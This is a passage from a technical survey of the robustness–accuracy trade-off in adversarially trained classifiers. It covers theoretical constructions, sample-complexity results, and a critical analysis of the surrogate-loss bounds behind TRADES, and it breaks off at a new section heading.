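Perhaps developers fail to find the robust classifier because they search only among classifiers that are too simple to be robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructs problems where this is provably true.

In one of them, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each of $n$ features independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ otherwise. The attacker may change every feature by up to $r = 0.5$. With 40,000 features, their sum has mean $800y$ and standard deviation 200, so the sign of the sum gives the wrong label only about 0.003% of the time. The attacker can shift the sum by 20,000, which almost always reverses the prediction. But rounding each feature to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding undoes the attacker's changes, so the rounding classifier's adversarial risk is the same as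 its clean error, about 0.003%.

Rounding is not a linear operation, and linear classifiers cannot match it. For linear classifiers that give each feature a weight of 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

$$A_r(f) + C(f)^{\gamma} \ge 1, \qquad \gamma = \frac{(r-0.02)^2}{2\ln(1/0.49)}.$$

(Nakkiran's formula has 0.01 where this one has 0.02, but the average of a feature times the label is $0.51-0.49=0.02$.) To see why, suppose the classifier uses $k$ features. It is wrong when all $k$ are wrong, so its clean error is at least $0.49^k$. It withstands the attack only if the features agree with the label by an average margin of more than $r$, but the expected margin is 0.02. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of such a margin is at most $e^{-k(r-0.02)^2/2}$. Eliminating $k$ from the two bounds gives the result.

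At $r = 0.5$, $\gamma$ is about 0.16, and a clean error of 1% implies an adversarial risk of at least 52%. The actual risk is close to 100%, because such a low clean error requires about 13,500 features, and the attacker can easily overcome their small average margin. A classifier with these weights can be robust only by relying on a single feature, which is wrong 49% of the time. The trade-off is therefore about as bad as it could be among these linear classifiers, but it disappears when all classifiers are allowed. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the bound holds for every classifier.

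Rounding is simple, but Nakkiran's other construction uses a function $g$ that takes exponential time to compute, even approximately. The function maps a string of $n$ bits to a label. The classifier's input is that string plus one extra number, which is $r$ if the label is 1 and 0 otherwise. An ordinary classifier reads the extra number and is always right. An attacker with radius $r$ can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute $g$. Under this attack, any classifier that runs in less than exponential time does barely better than guessing.

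These examples prove that simplicity can be the cause, but they don't establish that it is for photographs. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that explanation because deep networks are flexible enough to fit even randomly labelled images perfectly. However, fitting a training set is easier than predicting the right label throughout a ball around every likely input, so the objection weakens Nakkiran's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

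### How far the robust boundary moves

Suppose now that there is no restriction on the classifier at all. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, ask how far the most robust classifier then departs from the Bayes classifier. With two labels, a classifier is simply the region of inputs that it labels positive. Let $S_0$ be the Bayes classifier's region and $S_r$ a region with the lowest possible adversarial risk at radius $r$. Morris and colleagues compare the two inside a bounded window, using the Hausdorff distance $d_H$, which is the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. They prove that for $r \le 1$,

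$$d_H(S_r, S_0) \le \begin{cases} c_0\sqrt{r} & \text{if the boundary of } S_0 \text{ is Lipschitz,}\\ c_1\, r & \text{if it is also smooth.}\end{cases}$$

A Lipschitz boundary may have corners but no infinitely sharp spikes. For a Euclidean attacker, a smooth boundary has no corners and has limited curvature. The definition of smoothness depends on the attacker's norm, and under the maximum norm some polygons count as smooth.

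The theorem also needs assumptions about the data. Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ be the densities of positive and negative inputs, each weighted by how common its class is.

- Both densities are continuous, and near the Bayes boundary they are Lipschitz.
- Their sum is positive everywhere.
- Near the boundary, the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from it.

The second assumption rules out an empty gap between the classes. The theorem therefore applies to data in which the classes meet and the labels near the boundary are uncertain, a case that the separation argument of Yang and colleagues does not cover.

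The normally distributed classes studied by Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the smooth case. When 20% of inputs are positive and $\|\mu\| = 1$, the most robust boundary lies 0.077 from the Bayes boundary at $r = 0.1$ and 0.036 at $r = 0.05$, so halving the radius roughly halves the distance.

The proof is by contradiction. If $S_r$ sticks out a distance $D$ beyond $S_0$, we can cut a ball out of the protruding part and relabel it as negative. Negative inputs outnumber positive ones there by a margin of order $D$, so this corrects more errors than it creates. However, the attacker can now reach positive inputs across the new edge, which adds errors of order $dr/\rho$ per unit of volume, where $d$ is the input dimension and $\rho$ is the radius of the ball. If the Bayes boundary has corners, the ball can only be about as large as $D$, so the added errors are of order $dr/D$. Once $D$ is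 much larger than $\sqrt{dr}$, relabelling removes more errors than the attacker adds, which contradicts the assumption that $S_r$ had the lowest adversarial risk. Next to a smooth boundary there is room for a ball of fixed size, so the added errors are only of order $dr$, and $D$ can be no larger than that order.

Morris and colleagues also give a calculation suggesting that $\sqrt r$ is the best possible rate for corners. Rounding off a right-angled corner to a depth $s$ shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $s$, which reduces adversarial risk by an amount of order $rs$. It also mislabels an area of order $s^2$, where the densities differ by an amount of order $s$, which adds error of order $s^3$. These effects balance when $s$ is of order $\sqrt r$. The calculation is not a proof, because it uses an approximation to adversarial risk and considers only one way of rounding.

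A small movement of the boundary causes an even smaller increase in clean error, because the two classes are almost equally likely for the inputs whose predicted label changes. If the boundary moves by at most $D$, the wrongly labelled strip has a volume of order $D$ and the densities within it differ by at most order $D$, so the extra clean error inside the window is at most order $D^2$. This bound is of order $r$ for boundaries with corners and order $r^2$ for smooth ones. The $r^2$ rate matches the one Deng and colleagues found for adversarial training with smooth losses.

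In this theorem, the training radius controls in advance how much accuracy is lost to robust training, but it does not control adversarial risk. For example, when the classes are equally common and normally distributed with equal variance, the boundary does not move, yet attacks still raise the error. The user also cannot calculate a numerical bound from the rate without knowing $c_0$ or $c_1$, which depend on the unknown densities. For smooth boundaries, $c_1$ grows in proportion to $d$. On CIFAR-10, $d$ times the usual maximum-norm radius is about 96, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the rest of the constant is tiny.

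A version of the theorem for finite data has the same rates but needs a very large number of examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about $r^{-3d/2}$ examples for a Lipschitz boundary and slightly more than $r^{-2d}$ for a smooth one. With ten input variables ($d = 10$) and $r = 0.1$, the Lipschitz case needs about $10^{15}$ examples.

### How extra robust data can do harm

Raghunathan and colleagues show that limited data can create a trade-off even when the best predictor has no error of either kind. They assume the allowed changes never alter the correct label, which excludes constructions such as the stripes. Adversarial training then only adds correctly labelled examples to the training set, so it is surprising that it could worsen predictions on unaltered inputs.

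Their explanation uses noiseless linear regression with output $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2+\theta_3x_3$. Many coefficient vectors fit a small training set exactly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Suppose the true coefficients include $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$. The learner gets $\theta_3$ right and sets the other two coefficients to zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 1 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, the average squared error on clean inputs is 1.

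If we add the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct output, 1, the first two coefficients must sum to 1, and the choice with the smallest norm is one half each. This improves the first coefficient, but the second, which was exactly right, is now off by one half, and errors in the second count ten times as much. The average squared error rises to $\tfrac14(1+10) = 2.75$.

The harm comes from a mismatch between the norm the learner minimises and the way errors affect predictions on typical inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the harm cannot occur if all directions have equal variance, or if the augmented training set determines every coefficient. Consistent with this, they found on CIFAR-10 that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks as the training set grows.

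Unlabelled inputs can undo the loss of accuracy, because they show which directions affect accuracy. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. It then trains a robust model on both sets. In the regression setting, this means choosing the predictor whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the ordinary model's, among those that fit the labelled data and satisfy the robustness constraints. In the three-feature example, applying this rule with the added input as the constraint gives coefficients of 10/11 and 1/11 and reduces the average squared error to 0.09.

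Raghunathan and colleagues prove that with unlimited unlabelled data, this robust predictor's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its error is the same under attack as on clean data. Because the true coefficients satisfy all of the constraints, projecting the ordinary model onto the set of predictors that satisfy them cannot move it further from the true coefficients.

For neural networks on CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 unlabelled images and attacked the results with 20-step PGD at radius 8/255:

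| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Unlabelled images improve the clean and robust accuracy of both robust methods, so a good part of the loss in clean accuracy was due to limited data. But adversarial training with robust self-training is still 4.6 points less accurate on clean inputs than the ordinary model that used the same extra images, which is the fair baseline.

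### How many examples robust learning needs

If limited data is part of the problem, it matters how much more data robustness requires. The VC dimension $v$ of a class of classifiers measures its richness as the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, when some classifier in the class makes no errors, $n$ examples are enough for an error of order $v/n$, for any distribution. For robust learning, the best bound on the number of examples needed was exponential in $v$ until 2026.

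Two papers have removed this gap. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved in August that an adversarial risk of order $v/n$ is achievable when some classifier in the class has no adversarial risk. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, gave an independent proof and extended the result to the general case. Let $A^*$ be the lowest adversarial risk in the class. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, their learner's classifier $f$ satisfies

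$$A_r(f) \le A^* + c\left(\sqrt{\frac{A^*\,(v+\ln(1/\alpha))}{n}} + \frac{v+\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}\right),$$

where $c$ is a universal constant. This holds for every distribution and every set of allowed changes, and it matches the best possible rate for ordinary learning.

Any method that outputs a single member of the class can fail completely even when $v = 1$. This includes choosing the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set, which adversarial training tries to do. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead form random subsets of the training data by keeping each example with probability one half. They find the most robust classifier for each subset and take a majority vote. A single classifier may be wrong at some altered version of nearly every input, but different classifiers tend to be wrong at different altered versions, so the vote is usually right.

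When some classifier in the class has no adversarial risk, the proof counts the training examples that the vote would get wrong if they were left out of the data. For each of these $q$ examples, some altered input would then fool the vote. At least half of the classifiers trained without the example misclassify that input, while every classifier trained with it gets the input right. So if a classifier misclassifies one of the altered inputs, its training subset must have left out the corresponding example. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that at least one sixteenth of all subsets produce mistakes on $q/5$ or more of the $q$ altered inputs. Any one pattern of that many mistakes can come from at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets, because all of the corresponding examples must be missing. There must therefore be exponentially many patterns, but the VC dimension $v$ allows only about $(eq/v)^v$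 of them. It follows that $q$ is at most $60v$, however large the training set is.

The result concerns how much data is needed, so it does not contradict the theorems in which robustness reduces accuracy. The benchmark $A^*$ is the lowest adversarial risk in the class, which can be high, and the classifier that attains it can have a large clean error. The bound is also for the worst-case distribution, so on a particular distribution robust learning can still need more examples than ordinary learning.

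The learner is also hard to compute, because it needs an exact solution to the robust training problem on each subset, which nobody can guarantee for deep networks. Montasser also proves that for some classes the number of these solutions needed grows exponentially with $v$, no matter how many examples are available. For linear classifiers, the number grows only in proportion to $v$.

### Data with few underlying dimensions

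Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021) cite estimates that images vary along about 14 dimensions in MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, and about 35 in CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 pixel values per image. They prove that this kind of structure can eliminate the trade-off.

In their model, a few hidden features $z$ determine the label's probability, and the classifier sees $x = \varphi(Wz)$. The matrix $W$ spreads the hidden features over many inputs, and $\varphi$ is an increasing function applied to each input separately. The smallest nonzero singular value of $W$ measures how much a change in the hidden features affects $x$. If this value grows fast enough as the number of inputs increases, the adversarial risk of the Bayes classifier approaches the lowest possible.

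Suppose that one hidden feature has mean $y$ and variance 1, that the labels are equally common, and that $x$ consists of 100 copies of the feature. The Bayes classifier predicts the sign of the average. An attacker with Euclidean radius 0.5 can move this average by only 0.05, because the change has to be spread over all the copies. The adversarial risk is then 17.1%, compared with a clean error of 15.9%. With a single copy, the adversarial risk would be 30.9%. But a maximum-norm attacker with $r = 0.5$ can move every copy by 0.5, so the extra copies give no protection. The theorem therefore requires a more demanding growth rate for the maximum norm than for the Euclidean norm.

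Low-dimensional data does not protect every accurate classifier either. Javanmard and Mehrabi construct one whose adversarial risk stays above its clean error by a constant however many inputs there are. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case in which the data lie on a line segment in the plane and every label is positive. The classifier is right on the whole segment, but its boundary dips close to the segment at many narrow, evenly spaced notches. Attacks perpendicular to the segment succeed only on inputs directly below a notch, which are a vanishing fraction of the total. An attacker who can also move inputs along the segment can reach a notch from anywhere, so adversarial risk is 1.

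### Changing what counts as robust

Some researchers avoid the trade-off by redefining robustness. The usual robust loss compares the prediction at the altered input $x'$ with the label at the original input $x$, so a model that reports the true label probabilities at every input is not optimal. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proposes comparing the prediction with the true label probabilities at $x'$ instead, which makes that model optimal by construction. In the striped example, the Bayes classifier would then count as perfectly robust.

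The new definition is reasonable if the label describes the image as it looks after the change. But a spam message edited to resemble ordinary mail is still spam, and the recipient wants the filter to catch it. The new definition may count a miss as a correct answer, whereas the usual one counts it as an error. The new loss also requires the true label probabilities at altered inputs, which training data do not provide.

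Probabilistic robustness also relaxes the requirement. It counts a prediction as robust if it stays the same for at least a share $1-\kappa$ of random changes within radius $r$, where the user sets $\kappa$, the share of failures to tolerate. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats this as a way to balance average-case and worst-case performance. Overlap between classes still limits accuracy, and *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) derives an upper bound on the accuracy that any classifier can reach under the relaxed definition. The best achievable accuracy is at least as high as under the worst-case definition, because a prediction that stays the same under every change also meets the relaxed definition.

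The relaxation gives up most of the protection against a deliberate attacker. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and an image lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.03 from the decision boundary. A random change of length 0.5 moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a root-mean-square distance of only about 0.009, because nearly all of the change is parallel to the boundary. Fewer than one random change in 2,000 alters the label, so the prediction counts as robust even with $\kappa = 0.001$. An attacker who knows the right direction can alter the label with only 6% of the allowed change. Nakkiran's linear classifier also withstands random noise but is defeated by adversarial changes of the same size. Probabilistic robustness suits faults that occur by chance, such as sensor noise, but a small $\kappa$ puts no useful upper bound on adversarial risk.

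## Bounds from surrogate losses: the penalty weight in TRADES

Robust training methods minimise a surrogate loss in place of adversarial risk. If the loss is never smaller than the risk, a low loss guarantees a low risk. Zhang, Xing and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for their penalty-based method, TRADES. Several later methods reuse the TRADES penalty weight.

### How a surrogate loss limits clean error

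Suppose there are two labels, $-1$ and $+1$, and a network gives each input a score $g(x)$. The classifier $f$ predicts the sign of the score, so for an input $X$ with label $Y$, the product $g(X)Y$ is positive when the prediction is right. A surrogate loss $\phi$, such as the hinge loss $\phi(a)=\max(1-a,0)$, turns this product into a penalty. Let $R_\phi(g)$ be the average of $\phi(g(X)Y)$ and $R_\phi^*$ the lowest average that any score function can reach.

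At an input where the positive label has probability 0.8, predicting "negative" is wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%, which adds $\theta = 0.6$ to the error. A loss is classification-calibrated if, at every input where one label is more likely than the other, any score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher average loss than the best score. Without this property, a learner could minimise the loss and still predict the less likely label.

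The $\psi$-transform, which Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proposed in 2006, gives a lower bound on the extra loss from a wrong-signed score. It is the largest convex function of $\theta$ that never exceeds the smallest extra loss such a score can have at an input where the wrong label adds $\theta$ to the error. In the example, the best hinge score is 1, with an average loss of 0.4, and the best score that is not positive is 0, with an average loss of 1. The difference is 0.6, which equals $\theta$, and for the hinge loss $\psi(\theta)=\theta$ in general.

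Because $\psi$ is convex, the relation survives averaging over inputs. If $C^*$ is the clean error of the Bayes classifier, then

$$\psi\big(C(f)-C^*\big) \le R_\phi(g)-R_\phi^*.$$

The strength of this bound depends on the loss. The last column below gives the largest possible excess clean error when the excess loss is 0.05.

| Loss | $\phi(a)$ | $\psi(\theta)$ | Excess clean error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
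| Hinge | $\max(1-a,0)$ | $\theta$ | 5% |
| Sigmoid | $1-\tanh a$ | $\theta$ | 5% |
| Logistic | $\log_2(1+e^{-a})$ | $\tfrac12(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)+\tfrac12(1+\theta)\log_2(1+\theta)$ | 26% |
| Exponential | $e^{-a}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 31% |

The logistic loss, the two-label form of cross-entropy, has a much weaker bound than the hinge loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) cites a general result that explains why. For losses that curve as the logistic loss does, the bound on excess error shrinks no faster than the square root of the excess loss.

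### The theorem and its proof

Zhang, Xing and colleagues assume a non-negative, classification-calibrated loss with $\phi(0)\ge 1$. For every score function, every distribution and every $\lambda>0$, they prove that

$$A_r(f)-C^* \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(g)-R_\phi^*\big)+B_r(f)$$

$$\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(g)-R_\phi^*\big)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\phi\big(g(X)g(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

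The proof of the first inequality starts from the identity $A_r(f)=C(f)+B_r(f)$. Subtracting $C^*$ from both sides leaves the excess clean error $C(f)-C^*$ plus the boundary error $B_r(f)$ on the right, and the $\psi$-transform bounds the excess clean error.

The second inequality replaces the boundary error with a penalty that training can minimise:

1. Boundary error is at most boundary volume.
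2. An input counts towards boundary volume only if some $x'$ within the attack radius has a score of the opposite sign. The product $g(X)g(x')$ is then zero or negative, and dividing it by $\lambda$ does not make it positive.
3. The loss is at least 1 when its argument is zero or negative, so each such input adds at least 1 to the penalty before averaging. Every other input adds at least 0.

Step 3 requires $\phi(a)\ge1$ for every $a\le0$, which is slightly stronger than the stated condition $\phi(0)\ge1$. All four losses in the table meet the stronger condition because they never increase as $a$ grows.

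Zhang, Xing and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for losses that tend to zero as $a$ grows. Write $P$ for the penalty term. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and any tolerance $\xi>0$, there are a distribution, a score function and a value of $\lambda$ for which the excess adversarial risk $A_r(f)-C^*$ is exactly $\theta$ and

$$\psi(\theta-P)\;\le\; R_\phi(g)-R_\phi^* \;\le\; \psi(\theta-P)+\xi.$$

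The two sides of the theorem can therefore come arbitrarily close, and no better bound of this form holds for every distribution. But the proof uses a special case in which all the probability lies on two inputs and the classifier predicts "negative" everywhere, although positive labels are more common. No attack can change its predictions, so its boundary error is zero, and $\lambda$ is small enough to make the penalty almost vanish. The proof shows that the $\psi^{-1}$ term cannot be improved, but not that the penalty is close to the boundary error of a classifier that attacks can fool.

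### What changing λ does to the bound

Since the theorem holds for every $\lambda$, choosing a value cannot select a level of risk. Suppose we apply the hinge loss to a trained model. For 90% of inputs, the lowest product $g(X)g(x')$ that the attacker can reach is 2, and for the other 10% it is $-0.5$, so the boundary volume is 10%. The penalty is 0.20 at $\lambda=0.5$, 0.125 at $\lambda=2$ and 0.56 at $\lambda=4$. All three are valid upper bounds on the boundary volume, which stays the same because the model is fixed.

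A value of $\lambda$ is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 changes no prediction, but it has the same effect on the penalty as dividing $\lambda$ by 100.

The value of $\lambda$ affects which model training produces, but no choice of it guarantees a low adversarial risk, because the data may make one impossible. In the striped example, adversarial risk is at least one half at every $\lambda$.

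### From the theorem to the code

The two-label training objective is

$$\min_g\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(g(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\phi\big(g(X)g(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

Zhang, Xing and colleagues drop $\psi^{-1}$ to simplify the implementation and rely on $\lambda$ to approximately compensate. Dropping it changes nothing with the hinge and sigmoid losses. With the other two, the objective no longer gives the theorem's bound on excess risk, but it is still an upper bound on adversarial risk, because every mislabelled input has a loss of at least 1 and so $R_\phi(g)\ge C(f)$.

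The version for more than two labels departs further from the theorem. The network now outputs a list of probabilities $p(x)$, one for each label, and the objective becomes

$$\min\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(p(X),Y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|x'-X\|\le r}L\big(p(X),p(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy. In the theorem, $\lambda$ sits inside the loss and can never bring the penalty on a vulnerable input below 1. Here $1/\lambda$ multiplies the loss, so a small weight can make that penalty as small as the user likes, and the guarantee for every $\lambda$ is lost.

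Part of the guarantee still holds for large weights. Whenever the predicted labels at $X$ and $x'$ differ, the cross-entropy between the two outputs is at least one bit, so the penalty still bounds boundary volume if $1/\lambda$ is at least 1, or at least 1.44 when the loss uses natural logarithms.

*On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) points out that the inner search in the published code maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the sum of this divergence and the entropy of $p(X)$, which measures how uncertain the network is about the unaltered input. The entropy does not depend on $x'$, so leaving it out does not affect the search for the worst change. But the training penalty also uses the divergence alone, and without the entropy, the penalty on a vulnerable input can fall to almost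 nothing.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues do not check whether the new penalty is still an upper bound, but a small example settles the question. Suppose the network outputs (0.51, 0.49) for an image and (0.49, 0.51) for an altered copy. The predicted label has changed, so the image counts fully towards boundary volume, and towards boundary error if the first prediction was right. The penalty is only

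$$0.51\ln\frac{0.51}{0.49}+0.49\ln\frac{0.49}{0.51}\approx 0.0008.$$

A weight of about 1,250 would raise the weighted penalty to 1, but the main TRADES experiments use weights of 1 and 6. If the outputs are (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501), the weight must be about 125,000. The required weight keeps growing as the outputs get closer, so no fixed weight is enough, and the practical penalty does not bound boundary error.

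The penalty can also be large when no label changes. Moving from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1) leaves the prediction unchanged but gives a divergence of 0.31, nearly 400 times that in the first example. *THAT* (2021) describes a related problem with many classes, where the divergence sums over all of them and the many with small probabilities can dominate the total.

The full objective does still imply a looser bound, because uncertain predictions have a high clean loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives the true label of an unaltered input. If $p$ is at most one half, the clean loss is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If $p$ is larger and an attack changes the prediction, the clean loss and the penalty at weight 6 add up to at least

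$$-\ln p+6\big[\ln2+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)\big].$$

This expression has a minimum of 0.62, at $p\approx0.57$. The objective is therefore at least 0.62 on every input that counts towards adversarial risk, so the risk is at most 1.61 times the average objective. At weight 1, the factor is 2.41. The bound is informative only if the average objective is below 0.62 (or 0.41 at weight 1), and it holds only if the objective uses the true maximum of the penalty.

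Training only approximates that maximum. For each image, the algorithm adds a little random noise, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image. It then takes several projected gradient steps (ten on CIFAR-10) to increase the divergence, and updates the network to lower the clean loss plus the weighted penalty.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* states that the TRADES objective is never below the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues when the outside weight is at least 1. This follows if the measure of discrepancy obeys the triangle inequality, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in TRADES does not. For example, if an attack lowers the true label's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 in a two-label problem, the min-max loss is 0.69, but the TRADES loss at weight 1 is 0.47.

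### The tightness test

Zhang, Xing and colleagues measured the gap between the two sides of their theorem on a task with two labels, telling the MNIST digits 1 and 3 apart. They used the hinge loss, a small convolutional network and a maximum-norm radius of 0.1. An ordinarily trained network made no errors and had zero loss, so they set both $C^*$ and $R_\phi^*$ to zero. Their results imply these values:

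| $\lambda$ | Estimated adversarial risk | Estimated bound | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57% | 1.24% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.59% | 1.18% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.63% | 1.31% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.66% | 1.25% | 0.59 |

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" concludes that the bound is tight because the gap between it and the estimated risk is only about 0.006 as a probability. However, the bound is about twice the estimated risk. That hardly matters when the risk is 0.6%, but the paper's CIFAR-10 model with weight 6 has an adversarial risk of at least 43%, and a bound twice as high would be close to useless. The bound also neither rises nor falls steadily as $\lambda$ increases.

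These numbers are not certificates either. Zhang, Xing and colleagues estimated the worst-case penalty with a 20-step attack, which may underestimate it, so the true risk could exceed 1.24%.

### When a low loss leaves the risk high

Minimising a loss under attack, even exactly, does not always minimise adversarial risk. Frank discusses an example in which two equally common classes are both spread evenly over the same ball of radius $r$, and the attacker can move any input to the centre. Suppose the score is $1/n$ everywhere except at the centre, where it is $-1/n$. The classifier already mislabels negative inputs, and it mislabels positive inputs once the attacker moves them to the centre, so its adversarial risk is 1, compared with one half for a constant classifier. Yet its hinge loss under attack is $1+1/n$, which approaches the lowest possible value, 1, as $n$ grows.

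The same failure is possible for every convex loss. Frank regards such distributions as atypical, because when the inputs have a density, a standard convex loss fails only if essentially different classifiers tie for the lowest adversarial risk. Here, the classifiers "always positive" and "always negative" tie. The TRADES theorem still holds, but its penalty stays near 1 and the bound is uninformative.

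Some non-convex losses avoid the problem, such as the $\rho$-margin loss, which equals 1 for negative arguments and falls linearly to 0 at $a=\rho$. In the example, tiny scores have a loss of nearly 1, while a constant score of $\rho$ has an average loss of one half, so minimising the loss favours the better classifier. For losses with this property, Frank proves that adversarial risk exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times the excess loss. For convex losses, Frank's bounds depend on the data distribution, which the user does not know.

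*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves that maximising a convex loss over the attacker's changes gives no useful bound of this type for most model classes used in practice, even when the analysis is restricted to one such class. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) builds a smooth loss that lies above a $\rho$-margin loss and has such a bound under conditions on the model class and the data. The paper also reports better results than TRADES. The user sets $\rho$, but the excess loss still depends on the trained model.

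### Later bounds and what the user sets

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, propose friendly adversarial training, which stops the inner search soon after it finds a misclassified input. Their theorem bounds adversarial risk by the average clean loss plus the average of a second loss. When an attack succeeds, the second loss is a user-set margin $\rho$ plus the smallest loss among the misclassified altered inputs. When no attack succeeds, it is the largest loss the attacker can cause.

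Raising $\rho$ can only raise this bound for a given model. The proof also shows that the second loss alone is at least the adversarial risk, so adding the clean loss makes the bound looser than necessary. The user sets how many extra attack steps the algorithm takes after the first misclassification. More steps lowered clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stopped improving after about two. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. But their most accurate CIFAR-10 model in the TRADES comparison has 89.9% clean accuracy, while Zhang, Xing and colleagues report 95.3% for ordinary training of the same network design.

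A different bound weights the penalty by how vulnerable each input is. Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, start from

$$A_r(f)\le C(f)+\Pr\big[f(X)\ne f(z)\ \text{and}\ p_Y(z)<\tfrac12\big],$$

where $z$ is a change within the attack radius that alters the prediction, if one exists, and $p_Y(z)$ is the probability that the network gives the true label there. The proof is short. If $f(X)$ is correct and $f(z)$ is different, then $f(z)$ is wrong, and a label that does not come first cannot have a probability above one half. With two labels, the bound equals the adversarial risk (apart from exact ties).

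To train a network, they replace the second term with $2\lambda(1-p_Y(x'))$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where $x'$ comes from an attack and $\lambda$ is now a weight outside the loss. The weight is $1.8\lambda$ when the network gives an altered image's true label a probability of 0.1, and $0.2\lambda$ when the probability is 0.9. They acknowledge that this divergence is not an upper bound on the number of mistakes, so their training objective does not bound adversarial risk either.

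On CIFAR-10, their method reached 87.7% clean accuracy and 55.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.9% and 54.3% for TRADES. They used the test images to choose which saved version of each network to report, so the AutoAttack accuracies are probably somewhat too high. The comparison supports the weighted penalty as a training method, but the theorem does not imply a gain of any particular size.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, published a bound in May that follows the whole course of training. It limits the final model's average loss under attack by the sum of two terms:

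- a weighted average, over all iterations, of each updated model's loss on the adversarial examples made for the previous model;
- a weighted total of how far the distribution of adversarial examples drifts between iterations, measured by the Wasserstein distance (the least average distance that one distribution must move to become the other).

The result assumes that the models and the loss do not change too abruptly. With equal weights, the drift at iteration $t$ is multiplied by $t/T$, where $T$ is the number of iterations. If each iteration contributes 0.01 before weighting, the drift term after 1,000 iterations is about 5, which is far too large to be useful for most losses, so the drift has to shrink quickly as training proceeds.

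The attack radius caps each drift in advance, because no adversarial example is further than $r$ from its original. But the theorem adds up the changes over all pixel values, so at the usual radius on CIFAR-10 the cap is about 193, which is too large to be useful. The actual drift depends on the sequence of models that training produces.

| Bound | The user sets | Depends on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
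| Zhang, Xing and colleagues | $\lambda$ | Excess clean loss and worst-case penalty |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Margin $\rho$ in the theorem; extra attack steps and training radius in the algorithm | Clean loss and loss under attack |
| Yang, Kong and Kim | Penalty weight and label smoothing, in the algorithm only | Clean error, changed predictions and the true label's probability after an attack |
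| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | Weight of each iteration; size of the training changes | Loss at each iteration and drift between iterations |

### The kind of control this supports

None of these parameters can set the bound on adversarial risk in advance, because the terms that determine the bound's size are unknown until training ends. Certified control would require a proved upper limit on the worst-case penalty instead of an attack's estimate. For a linear score $g(x)=w^\top x+b$ and a Euclidean attacker who can move $X$ to any $X'$ within distance $r$, the worst case can be computed exactly, since the lowest possible value of $g(X)g(X')$ is $|g(X)|\,(|g(X)|-r\|w\|_2)$. But a linear classifier already has an exact certificate, and counting the inputs it leaves uncertified gives a bound at least as good as the surrogate penalty, which adds 1 or more for each of those inputs.

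Surrogate bounds are therefore more useful for designing a training objective than for certifying the trained model. On CIFAR-10, raising the TRADES penalty weight $1/\lambda$ increased accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy. This suggests that the weight can shift the trade-off in a chosen direction, but no setting came with a proved limit on adversarial risk.

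## Bounds estimated from data: transport penalties and sampled perturbation sets

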